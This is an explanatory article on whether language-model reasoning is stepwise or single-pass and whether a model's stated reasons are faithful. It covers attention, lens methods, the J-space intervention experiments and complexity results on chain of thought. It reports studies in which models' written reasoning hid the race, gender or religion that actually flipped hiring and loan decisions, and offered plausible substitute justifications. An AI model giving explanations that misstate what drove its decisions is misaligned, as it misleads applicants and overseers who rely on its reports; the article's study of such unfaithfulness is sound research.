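# Whether AI reasoning is a human-like process or a single-pass prediction, and what that means for explaining AI decisions

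## How a language model produces an answer, and what is in dispute

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. By repeating the calculation, the model can write an email, a mathematical proof or a verdict on a loan application. It can also write an explanation of its verdict, but people disagree about how far to trust that explanation. Some hold that a model reasons much as a person does, so its stated reasons should be taken about as seriously as a person's, while others hold that it only predicts words, including the words it gives as reasons.

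Suppose a warehouse firm uses a language model to screen applications for a job as logistics coordinator. The model receives the job posting, one applicant's profile and an instruction to answer yes or no. It answers "no". A recruiter types "Why did you reject this candidate?" and the model replies that the candidate lacks experience with inventory software, which the posting calls for. This reason is sensible, since the posting does include that criterion and the profile does not list the experience. The recruiter still does not know whether the missing experience had anything to do with the "no".

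The applicant is fictional, but courts and regulators are already dealing with AI hiring software. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a federal judge in California let class-action claims proceed against Workday, whose AI screening software nearly every Fortune 500 company uses. The plaintiffs allege that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as "high risk".

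### From text to one word

Before the model does anything, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "no" is one token, while an unusual surname may take three or four. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a vocabulary size of about 128,000. The larger of its two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is used here to illustrate the scale of the remaining steps.

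Each token becomes a row of numbers. These numbers, and all those the model goes on to compute from them, are its activations. They go through a stack of layers in a fixed order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, and each takes in 7,168 numbers for every position in the text. In the standard design a layer does not overwrite what it receives. It computes an adjustment and adds it to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat as a communication channel: one layer adds information and any later layer can read it. (DeepSeek-V4 uses a more elaborate form of this addition.)

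One part of each layer works on every position separately. The other part, attention, moves information between positions. An attention head, which is one of many such units running side by side in a layer, gives each position up to the current one a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the head takes a weighted average of what it reads at those positions:

*r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j*

Here *v_j* is the information the head reads at position *j*, *A_ij* is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and *r_i* is the result. If a head at the end of the screening prompt puts a weight of 0.7 on "inventory" in the posting, 0.2 on the applicant's last job title and 0.1 on everything else, it brings mostly information about "inventory" to the place where the answer is about to appear. Without attention, a model could use only the current token. Elhage and colleagues show that a model with no layers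 can learn little beyond which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" tends to follow "Barack".

After the last layer, the model turns the activations at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, it raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. With invented scores, and ignoring all but four tokens, the screening decision might look like this:

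| Possible next token | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| no | 3.0 | 64% |
| yes | 2.2 | 29% |
| No | 0.5 | 5% |
| maybe | −0.5 | 2% |

Software then picks a token, either by always taking the most likely one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Under a random draw, the same application gets "yes" 29 times in 100, so a true explanation of a "no" would include luck. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This time the model might give a 97% probability to a marker that ends the reply, and the loop stops when the software picks that marker.

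One run through all the layers is a forward pass, or single pass, so "single-pass prediction" strictly describes one token. The sentence about inventory software takes about fifteen passes, and the token chosen after each pass becomes input to the next. Mainstream models still work by this loop, but the one-token description has exceptions. DeepSeek-V4 includes an extra module that predicts one token further ahead, and *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) lists emerging alternatives to the token-by-token design, including diffusion models.

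### Where the reasons come in

Sometimes a model gives no reasons for its answer. Gao and colleagues told fourteen models to screen applicants and reply with only "yes" or "no". They switched off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, and always took the most likely token. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, which was typical either of Black or of White Americans. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, the name alone changed the answer in 1,396 pairs, and 953 of those favored the White-coded name. Newer models showed either no significant racial gap or a small one in the opposite direction, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed none. But every model from 2024 or later still gave different answers to the two profiles in at least 547 pairs. A name could therefore change an individual decision even where the totals balanced out, and the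 rejected applicant would have only the word "no" to inspect.

A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers. This text is called written reasoning, or chain of thought, and a model trained to produce it before answering is called a reasoning model. The same network can work with or without this step. DeepSeek-V4, for example, has a "Non-think" mode and two "Think" modes. Written reasoning can change the answer because it goes back into the model as input.

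Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found this in a hiring screen. When they added a description of Meta's company culture to the prompt, three leading models favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points if they answered directly. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A recruiter who asks for reasoning first may therefore get a different decision, and that reasoning is poor evidence of how the model decides when it answers directly.

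The warehouse recruiter, by contrast, asked for reasons after the model had answered. This post-hoc, or after-the-fact, explanation cannot have caused the "no", which was already in the text when the explanation's first token appeared. The explanation could still be true, because attention allows later passes to draw on activations at earlier positions, including the position that produced the "no", and these retain some trace of the original computation. The model might use that trace, or it might work from the posting, the profile and the word "no" to a reason that fits them, as any outsider could. Both processes can produce the same sentence about inventory software.

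### Three questions in one contrast

The popular view is that language models predict words and invent reasons when asked, unlike people, who reason in steps and know their reasons. The Bullshit Machines, an instructional website about language models, says that a model cannot reflect on its past actions, so it guesses at a plausible explanation when someone asks why it did something.

The contrast between a human-like process and a single-pass prediction raises three separate questions. The first is whether the process is stepwise, with later stages depending on the results of earlier ones. The second is whether it resembles human thinking, and the third is whether the explanation given for it is true. An answer to one does not settle the others. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s worked by brute-force search, which is stepwise but very unlike a grandmaster's thinking,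 yet a log of the search would be a true account of how it chose a move. People can also sincerely give false accounts of their own reasons, which psychologists call confabulation, so a human thought process does not guarantee a true explanation.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They worried about explanations that are highly plausible but have low faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the convincing explanation that comes with it for the model's actual reasoning, whereas a clumsy explanation would at least have made the judge cautious.

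Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because raters who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so requiring perfect faithfulness would rule out every explanation without helping people decide which ones to rely on.

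A more promising check is to change the input and see whether the answer changes. In the warehouse case, someone could add inventory software to the profile. If the model still answers "no", the missing software was not the only obstacle to an interview. One can also change something the explanation leaves out, such as the applicant's name. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never acknowledged either.

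*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from lending. The researchers changed one sentence, about the applicant's religion, in an otherwise identical loan application. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would pass for careful underwriting. Because one such difference could be chance, the researchers tested 2,500 applications and found a shift of 3.7 percentage points in favor of applicants from minority religions.

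Both findings concern reasoning written before the answer, so they do not directly measure the recruiter's kind of explanation. They also do not show that the stated reasons are bad. High debt justifies refusing a loan whether or not it produced the refusal, and missing software experience may well justify a rejection. Faithfulness concerns only whether the stated reasons produced the decision. No one can observe this directly in a large model, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, describes the validation of those tests as an open problem, with conclusions that vary by task and model.

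### Who takes which side

*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, brings together several participants in the dispute. Two months earlier, a model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, describes that model as "reasoning like a human would", claiming both that it works in steps and that its reasoning is human-like.

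The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that written reasoning improves results, but says that the text is not necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model and that much of it can be removed without loss. Mitchell is also skeptical that models reason like people, and explained why the following month in a Quanta Magazine podcast, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University goes further and doubts that there is a real chain of thought for the text to be faithful to. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that models do "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching, and that the written reasoning is a kind of mumbling that jogs the memory.

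In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that calling an AI "just a next-token predictor" confuses the task that shaped it with how it works inside. An influential theory in neuroscience holds that brains also learn by predicting their next sensory input, yet nobody concludes that a person doing arithmetic is merely predicting. If Alexander is right, his argument removes one reason to think AI reasoning is unlike human reasoning, but it doesn't show that the two are alike and has no bearing on whether a model's stated reasons are true.

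None of the researchers in the Quanta essay denies that the models get impressive results. Bubeck finds it more productive to discuss what they can do than how they do it. That is reasonable in mathematics, because a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. A hiring decision can't be checked that way, so Mitchell's wish for "the right answer for the right reason" matters much more there.

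Outsiders also have little to examine, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their models' raw written reasoning private. For the unit distance result, OpenAI had released only a summary of the chain of thought, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model, although Bubeck told Quanta that anyone could look at the chain of thought itself.

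## What happens inside a single pass

Developers train a language model on text whose next token they already know. They adjust the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes, to raise the probability of the correct token. This goal is called "next-token prediction", and it does not specify how the trained model computes its prediction. A model could learn to continue "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7 =" with "49" by storing the whole string, by guessing from the look of the numbers, or by adding, doubling and adding again.

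Scott Alexander supports this distinction in a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten by comparing how people and models came to be. Evolution selected human genomes for survival and reproduction, but a genome is too small to store a native language or a mother's face, so evolution also produced brains that learn. Alexander thinks their most powerful method is predictive coding, in which the brain compares its predictions with what it senses and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. For an AI, the company that builds it corresponds to evolution, and next-token prediction corresponds to predictive coding.

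A person working on a math problem is not thinking about reproduction, even though evolution selected the brain for it. Similarly, a model's training goal need not appear anywhere in its internal computation. Alexander's example is a literal prediction task, working out where a line of text will break. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that the model represents the relevant quantities, such as the number of characters so far, as helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates the curves to compare them.

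Alexander goes further and concludes that the structures prediction has built in people and in AIs both "look like good, normal thinking". The argument is too weak to support this conclusion, because two systems that learned by predicting could still work as differently as the chess computer and the grandmaster.

The comparison with the brain is also shaky. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain's activity predictive coding explains, and some critics think the theory is flexible enough to fit almost any result. Alexander, who takes his description of the theory from Wikipedia, says the analogy with AI is very close but not exact. In predictive coding, the brain uses prediction errors to perceive from moment to moment as well as to learn. A language model gets its error signal during training. When a recruiter uses the finished model, its weights stay fixed, and nothing in the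 pass compares the predicted token with a real one. Finding out what procedure the model follows requires examining its layers.

### Reading the middle layers

At the end of a pass, the model turns its last activations into a score, or logit, for every token. The simplest way to inspect an earlier layer is to apply this final step to that layer's activations, skipping the layers in between. Researchers call this the logit lens. It works well in late layers but often produces gibberish in earlier ones, because the layers also change the format in which they store information, and the final step is suited to the last layer's format.

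*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, corrects for the change of format with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes in response to a small change in each input.

To build the lens for one layer, the researchers start with the activations at that layer, at some position in a text. They calculate how a tiny increase in each of these numbers would change each number at the final layer, both at the same position and at every later one. If raising the fifth number by 0.01 raises the twelfth final number by 0.03, the entry for that pair is 3. In a model as wide as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 7,168 numbers per position, the table would have about 51 million entries. The researchers then average the tables over many positions and over a thousand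 passages of ordinary text:

*J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t), over all passages and all positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t*

Here *h_ℓ,t* is the list of activations at layer *ℓ* and position *t*, *h_final,t′* is the list at the final layer and position *t′*, and the fraction stands for the table of rates of change between them. To read a layer, the researchers multiply its activations by the averaged table and then apply the model's usual final steps:

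*lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))*

"Norm" rescales the numbers, *W_U* (the model's own table) turns them into token scores, and "softmax" converts those scores into probabilities using powers of *e*. Without *J_ℓ*, the formula would be the logit lens.

The averaging matters most because, in a single text, an activation might make the word "eight" more likely for reasons peculiar to that sentence. Averaging over a thousand unrelated passages leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model produce a certain word, now or later. The result is a ranked list of words, many of which the model never goes on to write.

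Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, so layer 71 is 71 percent of the way through the model. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, the lists are mostly noise for the first third of the layers. They don't know whether those layers contain nothing readable or the lens fails to read it. Coherent words appear from about layer 38, and after about layer 92 the list switches to the token the model is about to produce.

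In one test, researchers told the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while computing 3² − 2 without writing it out. They applied the lens partway through the word "crookedly". Through the layers, the list went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers "edly", the next piece of the word. The output of that pass alone would have looked like pure copying.

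The researchers also compared their Jacobian lens with the older tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final output from every layer. The tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. But the tuned lens tended to go straight to the answer. On a question where the model reaches "red" by way of the planet Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". A tool that predicts a model's output well can therefore hide how the model reaches it.

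*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reports a test of the Jacobian lens outside Anthropic. It uses Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers and publicly available weights, and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" overtake it at layer 25. This reproduces the reading on one prompt, though a word can appear in a readout without affecting the answer.

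### From 21 to 49

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a calculation with a known order of steps, "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The model answered 49 without writing out any steps. Inside the pass, the values 21, 42 and 49 were missing from the readout for roughly the first third of the layers. They then rose together, and around layer 71 they separated in the order the calculation requires (21, then 42, then 49).

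To check that the model was using these values, the researchers replaced them. Suppose they want the model to proceed as if 4 + 17 were 30. They average the activations over many prompts in which the first sum comes to 30, subtract the average over prompts in which it comes to 21, and add the difference to the activations at a single layer. If the later layers use this number, the answer should move toward 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. The replacement worked only at certain depths, and these matched the readout:

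| Value | Step | When it tops the readout | Where replacing it changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4 + 17 | First, around layer 71 | Around layer 71 |
| 42 | 21 × 2 | About eight layers later | Around layer 79 |
| 49 | 42 + 7 | In the final layers | In the last few layers |

Replacing 21 too late in the pass had no effect, presumably because the model had already used it. So the model computes this sum in steps within a single pass, and each result depends on the one before.

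Another test, on Sonnet 4.5, shows this dependence more clearly. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number led to different answers because different steps remained. If 63 were merely associated with one answer, it should have favored that answer in both cases. The readout also contained the word "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" gave 70 again, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

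The readout contained 21 as a finished result, and swapping the representations of 4 or 17 made essentially no difference to the answer, so the first addition evidently ran in a form that the lens does not pick up. The last addition was partly visible, since swapping the 7 made the corresponding answer more likely, but not the most likely. The lens therefore shows the order of the main results but misses much of the arithmetic that produced them.

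### Spiders and ants

Few questions divide into steps as clearly as a sum does. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model needs to know at least which animal spins webs and how many legs it has, unless it has stored a direct association between webs and the number eight. The Jacobian lens detects the word "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, even though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

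The lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, meaning a pattern of activations that tends to make the model produce that token. To swap two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each direction the activations contain and exchange the amounts:

*h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)*

*V* holds the directions for "spider" and "ant", *c* holds the amount of each, and *σ* swaps the two amounts. If the activations contain 5.0 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the formula subtracts 4.8 units of "spider", adds 4.8 of "ant", and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. After this swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6 because the later layers retrieved the number of legs for whichever animal the earlier layers supplied.

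The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step factual questions, each time replacing the unspoken middle concept with a random one of the same kind. They counted a trial as a success only if the model's top answer changed to the one that fit the new concept. That happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" direction might already contain some "8" and the "ant" direction some "6", so that swapping the animals simply inserts the answer. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which the two kinds of swap worked. If swapping the animals only inserted the answer, both should have worked at the same depth. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier, which fits a process that identifies the animal first and then finds the number.

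The failed trials are harder to interpret. The model may have taken a shortcut from question to answer, or the swap may have missed the form in which the model represented the concept. A larger test with countries, months, animals and number words suggests that the second explanation accounts for some of the failures. The researchers applied the same kind of swap to sixteen sorts of factual prompt. Exchanging France for China, for example, changed the capital, the language and the continent together, as it should. Of 192 swaps, 76 succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked and none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Failures clustered where the original concept had registered only weakly in the lens before the swap. The 70% is therefore the success rate of this particular intervention, not the share of questions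 that a model answers in steps.

Some of these misses occur because the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token. "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black". To get around this, the researchers built directions for about 12,700 common words from the activations just before each word. They could then change the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German by swapping the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven. Swapping only the first tokens of the two names did not work. Even so, a readout is a list of words without grammar, so seeing "spider", "legs" and "eight" in it doesn't show how the model connects them.

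The swaps also show that a pass can involve planning beyond the next token. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens detected "fight" before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well, so the planned ending was already influencing the choice of earlier words.

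### Suppressing the representations

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of a model's activity that a few of these word directions can capture. About 25 directions are active at a typical position in the middle layers, and together they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. If models reason in the J-space, removing it should damage some abilities far more than others.

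To test this, the researchers found the ten most active word directions at every position, across a band of layers, and set the activations along them to zero. They spared any token among the model's ten most likely outputs, to remove intermediate results without removing the answer. They did this at three strengths, each covering a different range of layers. At the strongest setting, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from close to 100% to nearly zero.

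They then tested the model on fourteen tasks. Even at the highest strength, it did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice exam questions, finding an answer within a given passage, judging sentiment and grammatical acceptability, and picking the odd one out of a set. But it did much worse at decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, translating, answering trivia questions and writing sonnets, with scores well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its scores on math word problems fell much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once.

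Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that without the J-space Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". This overstates the results. The experiment removed only the ten strongest directions at a time, not the whole J-space, and Claude's performance held up on exam questions in subjects such as law and medicine. The researchers say they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They propose that a model uses it when an intermediate result has to go to whatever operation the current task calls for, and bypasses it for well-practiced operations.

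Two of their experiments support this, because each uses the same fact for both purposes. In the first, they gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The second experiment returns to the line-break task that Alexander used as an example. When the model was only continuing a text with lines of even length, no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked what letter the character count begins with, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from F (for "forty-six") to S. The helices represented the count throughout, but it entered the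 J-space only when the task required it for something other than placing the line break.

Both descriptions in the popular dispute therefore fit the same model. Part of a pass chains results together, and part is closer to a practiced reflex, although the reflex can involve elaborate calculation too. A yes-or-no hiring screen could work either way. The model might first arrive at something like "no inventory experience" and base its "no" on that, as with the spider. Or it might sort the profile the way it sorts reviews into positive and negative. The second possibility matters for explanations because the lens picks up only what a model is disposed to put into words, so the readout could contain little of what decided the answer.

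### Hesitation in people and across layers

A process can work in steps without being human-like, so one closer test is whether the questions that make people hesitate also cause difficulty inside a pass. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) tested this in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (a transformer is the standard layered design described earlier). They used 20 openly available models: 18 language models, ranging from 124 million to 405 billion weights, and two vision models. The tests covered six domains: recalling capital cities, recognizing them, sorting animals into categories, resolving conflicts with gender stereotypes, judging logical arguments and recognizing distorted images.

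Many of the questions had a tempting wrong answer. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is the city that comes to mind. At each layer *ℓ*, the researchers used the logit lens to compare the two:

*Δ_ℓ = log p_ℓ(correct answer) − log p_ℓ(tempting answer)*

A negative value means that this layer favors the tempting answer. From these values they calculated a "change of mind" score, which is zero if no layer ever favors the tempting answer. Otherwise, the score is how far *Δ* rises from its lowest value by the last layer, counting only the rise up to zero. If *Δ* falls to −2 in a middle layer and ends at +1, the score is 2. If it ends at −0.5 instead, the score is 1.5. A second measure, "time to decision", is the layer from which the model favors the correct answer through to the last layer.

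Both scores were generally higher for questions with a tempting answer, although the change-of-mind score did not follow this pattern for gender stereotypes and logical arguments. On the questions about capitals, the medium-sized OLMo-2 13B favored tempting answers like Chicago in its middle layers and correct ones like Springfield at the end. Throughout their layers, the smallest model, GPT-2, favored the tempting answer and the largest, Llama-3.1 405B, favored the correct one. Medium-sized models tended to have the highest change-of-mind scores.

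The researchers then compared the models with people. They had 56 volunteers type the capitals while software recorded their keystrokes, including how often they pressed backspace. For the animals, they used an earlier experiment in which 108 people moved a mouse toward one of two categories. If someone starts toward "fish" before clicking "mammal" for a whale, the mouse's path bends. The other comparisons used accuracy and response times. They had no human data for the gender questions, so the comparison covered five domains.

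For each model, Hu and colleagues first predicted each human measure from the final layer alone, using the model's uncertainty and its confidence in the correct answer. They then added one measure of how the model's preferences changed across the layers, and tested whether the prediction improved enough to justify the extra complexity. In many cases it did, and the same was true when they started from a middle layer instead of the last. So the layers contain information that the final output lacks about how difficult people find the questions. The test did not directly compare the measures of change across layers with the final-layer measures, and many of the former explained almost none of the variation between questions on their own.

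Larger models were not always more human-like. Their layer measures predicted human accuracy and response times better for recognizing capitals and judging arguments, but worse for sorting animals. For recalling capitals, the benefit of size leveled off. A very capable model may classify the whale too easily to show any trace of the conflict that people feel, though the study doesn't test this explanation. The language models came from six families first released in 2024 or earlier.

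These results are good evidence that similar things make a question hard for people and for models, but weaker evidence that both deal with the difficulty in the same way. The researchers compared overall summaries of processing and did not try to match particular layers with particular moments in a person's thinking. They also relied mainly on the logit lens, which is unreliable in early layers. They got similar results with the tuned lens where one was available, but Gurnee and colleagues found that it skipped intermediate steps.

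### Where a pass differs from a brain

Gurnee and colleagues make a more specific comparison, with the global workspace theory of consciousness. In this theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialized processes that run in parallel without awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to many processes at once, including those for speech and deliberate reasoning. The researchers argue that the J-space plays a similar role in a language model, but they take no position on whether it involves any experience.

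Anthropic invited two of the theory's main proponents to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) accept much of the parallel and call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also ask for evidence of "ignition". When a person becomes aware of a stimulus, brain activity jumps into a widespread and lasting state about a quarter of a second after the stimulus appears, rather than building up gradually. The Anthropic team then fed Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names in ordinary sentences. In the early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From around layer 38, they settled close to the activations for one country or the other. That resembles ignition, though Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the competition is as sharp as in the brain.

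Capacity is harder to compare, because many of the model's 25 active word directions are near-synonyms or aspects of one idea. People can usually hold three or four items in working memory. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. The larger difference is that a model can use attention to retrieve what it computed at any earlier position in the text, whereas the contents of human working memory fade within seconds.

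In the brain, later areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and these loops can sustain a thought for as long as a person attends to it. A single pass of a standard language model has no such loops, because information moves through the layers in only one direction. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as a key difference, because a model with no activity of its own can only react to input. They add that successive layers might serve some of the same functions as successive moments in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues make this point more precisely, noting that a stack of layers can reproduce what a looping network does, but only for as many rounds as there are layers. To carry a line of reasoning further, the model has to produce output and take it back as input.

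## What written reasoning adds to a single pass

A model with 61 layers sends every token through all 61, whether the question is easy or hard. A longer prompt gives it more positions to process in parallel, but doesn't increase its serial depth, the number of steps that can follow one another. Many tasks don't need more depth. A model can check every line of a profile for "inventory" at once, because no check depends on the others. But fixed depth is a limitation when each step needs the result of the previous one.

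Suppose five cups stand in a row in the order ABCDE. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 3 gives CBADE, then swapping those in 3 and 5 gives CBEDA, and swapping those in 4 and 2 gives CDEBA. An observer who updates the order after each swap needs only the current order and the next swap. A model that answers in one pass has to work out the final order with a fixed number of layers, however many swaps there are.

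The order of the swaps matters, so counting them isn't enough. Making the second swap before the first gives EBADC instead of CBEDA. In an easier game, each move would shift the whole row a few places, and cups pushed off one end would return at the other. A model could then add up the shifts in any order and apply the total once.

The cup game is a simplified example, but *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) points out that more familiar tasks contain the same kind of problem. These include following a chess game from a list of "from" and "to" squares, working out what a Python program does to its variables, and working out who holds which coin at the end of a story.

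### What the theorems say

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input, *n*. Two of its classes matter for the cups:

- **TC⁰** contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input. The number of gates may grow as a power of *n*, and a gate may count its inputs, for example by switching on if at least ten of them are on.
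- **NC¹** contains the problems that a circuit of simple two-input gates can solve if its number of layers grows in proportion to log *n*. Doubling the input then adds only a constant number of layers.

A single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. Tracking five cups is among the hardest problems in NC¹, meaning that any other problem in the class can be converted into it. According to a widely held conjecture, the hardest problems in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰. If so, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot track the cups correctly through every sequence, however long, in a single pass, whatever its weights.

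Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked what changes when the transformer may write tokens before it answers. They treat the model as a function *f* that takes a text and returns the next token. Writing *k* tokens means applying *f* repeatedly to its own growing output:

*f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))*

The dot means "followed by". What the model can compute depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the input:

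| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* (10 for an input of 1,000) | Only problems in L, the class that needs working memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and possibly more |
| Up to a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary algorithm can solve in a time bounded by a power of *n* |

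A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Tracking the cups takes 120 states, one for each possible order. So a model that writes down the new order after every shuffle can track any number of shuffles, because each pass applies only one. A few extra tokens don't help in the same way. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) later tightened the bound in the second row of the table, showing that a transformer that writes only about log *n* tokens is still confined to TC⁰.

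The positive results come from a construction in which each written token carries out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The construction uses an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified layer design. It proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

### Problems of a fixed size

These limits describe what happens as *n* grows without bound. A deep enough network can still handle any fixed number of shuffles in a single pass, whether 20 or 2,000. The required depth also grows slowly, because a network can combine shuffles before computing any cup's position. With eight shuffles, it can compute the joint effect of the first and second, the third and fourth, and so on, all at once. That leaves four combined shuffles, which it pairs again to get two, and then one. Eight shuffles take three rounds, and 1,024 take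 ten.

Merrill and Sabharwal turn this into a guarantee for a transformer with *d* layers:

*longest input it can handle ≈ 2^((d − 9)/4)*

For 61 layers, the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this gives 2¹³, or about 8,000, shuffles without any written reasoning. Again, this means that some setting of the weights would work. The same paper also reports experiments on small transformers trained on a version of the cup task that uses 60 of the 120 orders. Adding about five layers doubled the number of shuffles a model could track with at least 95% accuracy. Making the layers wider helped far less, with each doubling of the width adding only about seven shuffles.

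He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained models on the same version of the task and found that models with 2 layers could track about 8 shuffles in one pass, those with 4 layers about 30, and those with 8 layers about 110. Four-layer models that learned to write the current order after each shuffle got every answer right at every length tested, up to 128 shuffles.

A single pass through such a task can proceed in steps without resembling what a person does. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examined the activations of models trained to track shuffles and found that the models combined neighboring shuffles in rounds, roughly as described above. Some models first used a shortcut, checking whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. The paper found no evidence of a model following the cups one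 shuffle at a time, as a person would.

For an everyday decision like the warehouse screen, which involves one short profile and a few criteria, the theorems don't show that a sound "yes" or "no" requires written reasoning. Nor do they show that a model that answers directly has skipped any steps.

### The 100-step rule

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made a related argument about brains. As Feldman (1986) restates it in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, people react in a few hundred milliseconds across a wide range of tasks, which is only about 100 times as long as a neuron takes to switch. That leaves time for about 100 neural steps in a row, while a conventional computer program for recognizing a face or a word might need many thousands. Feldman concluded that the brain can't work like a conventional computer and must do a great deal in parallel.

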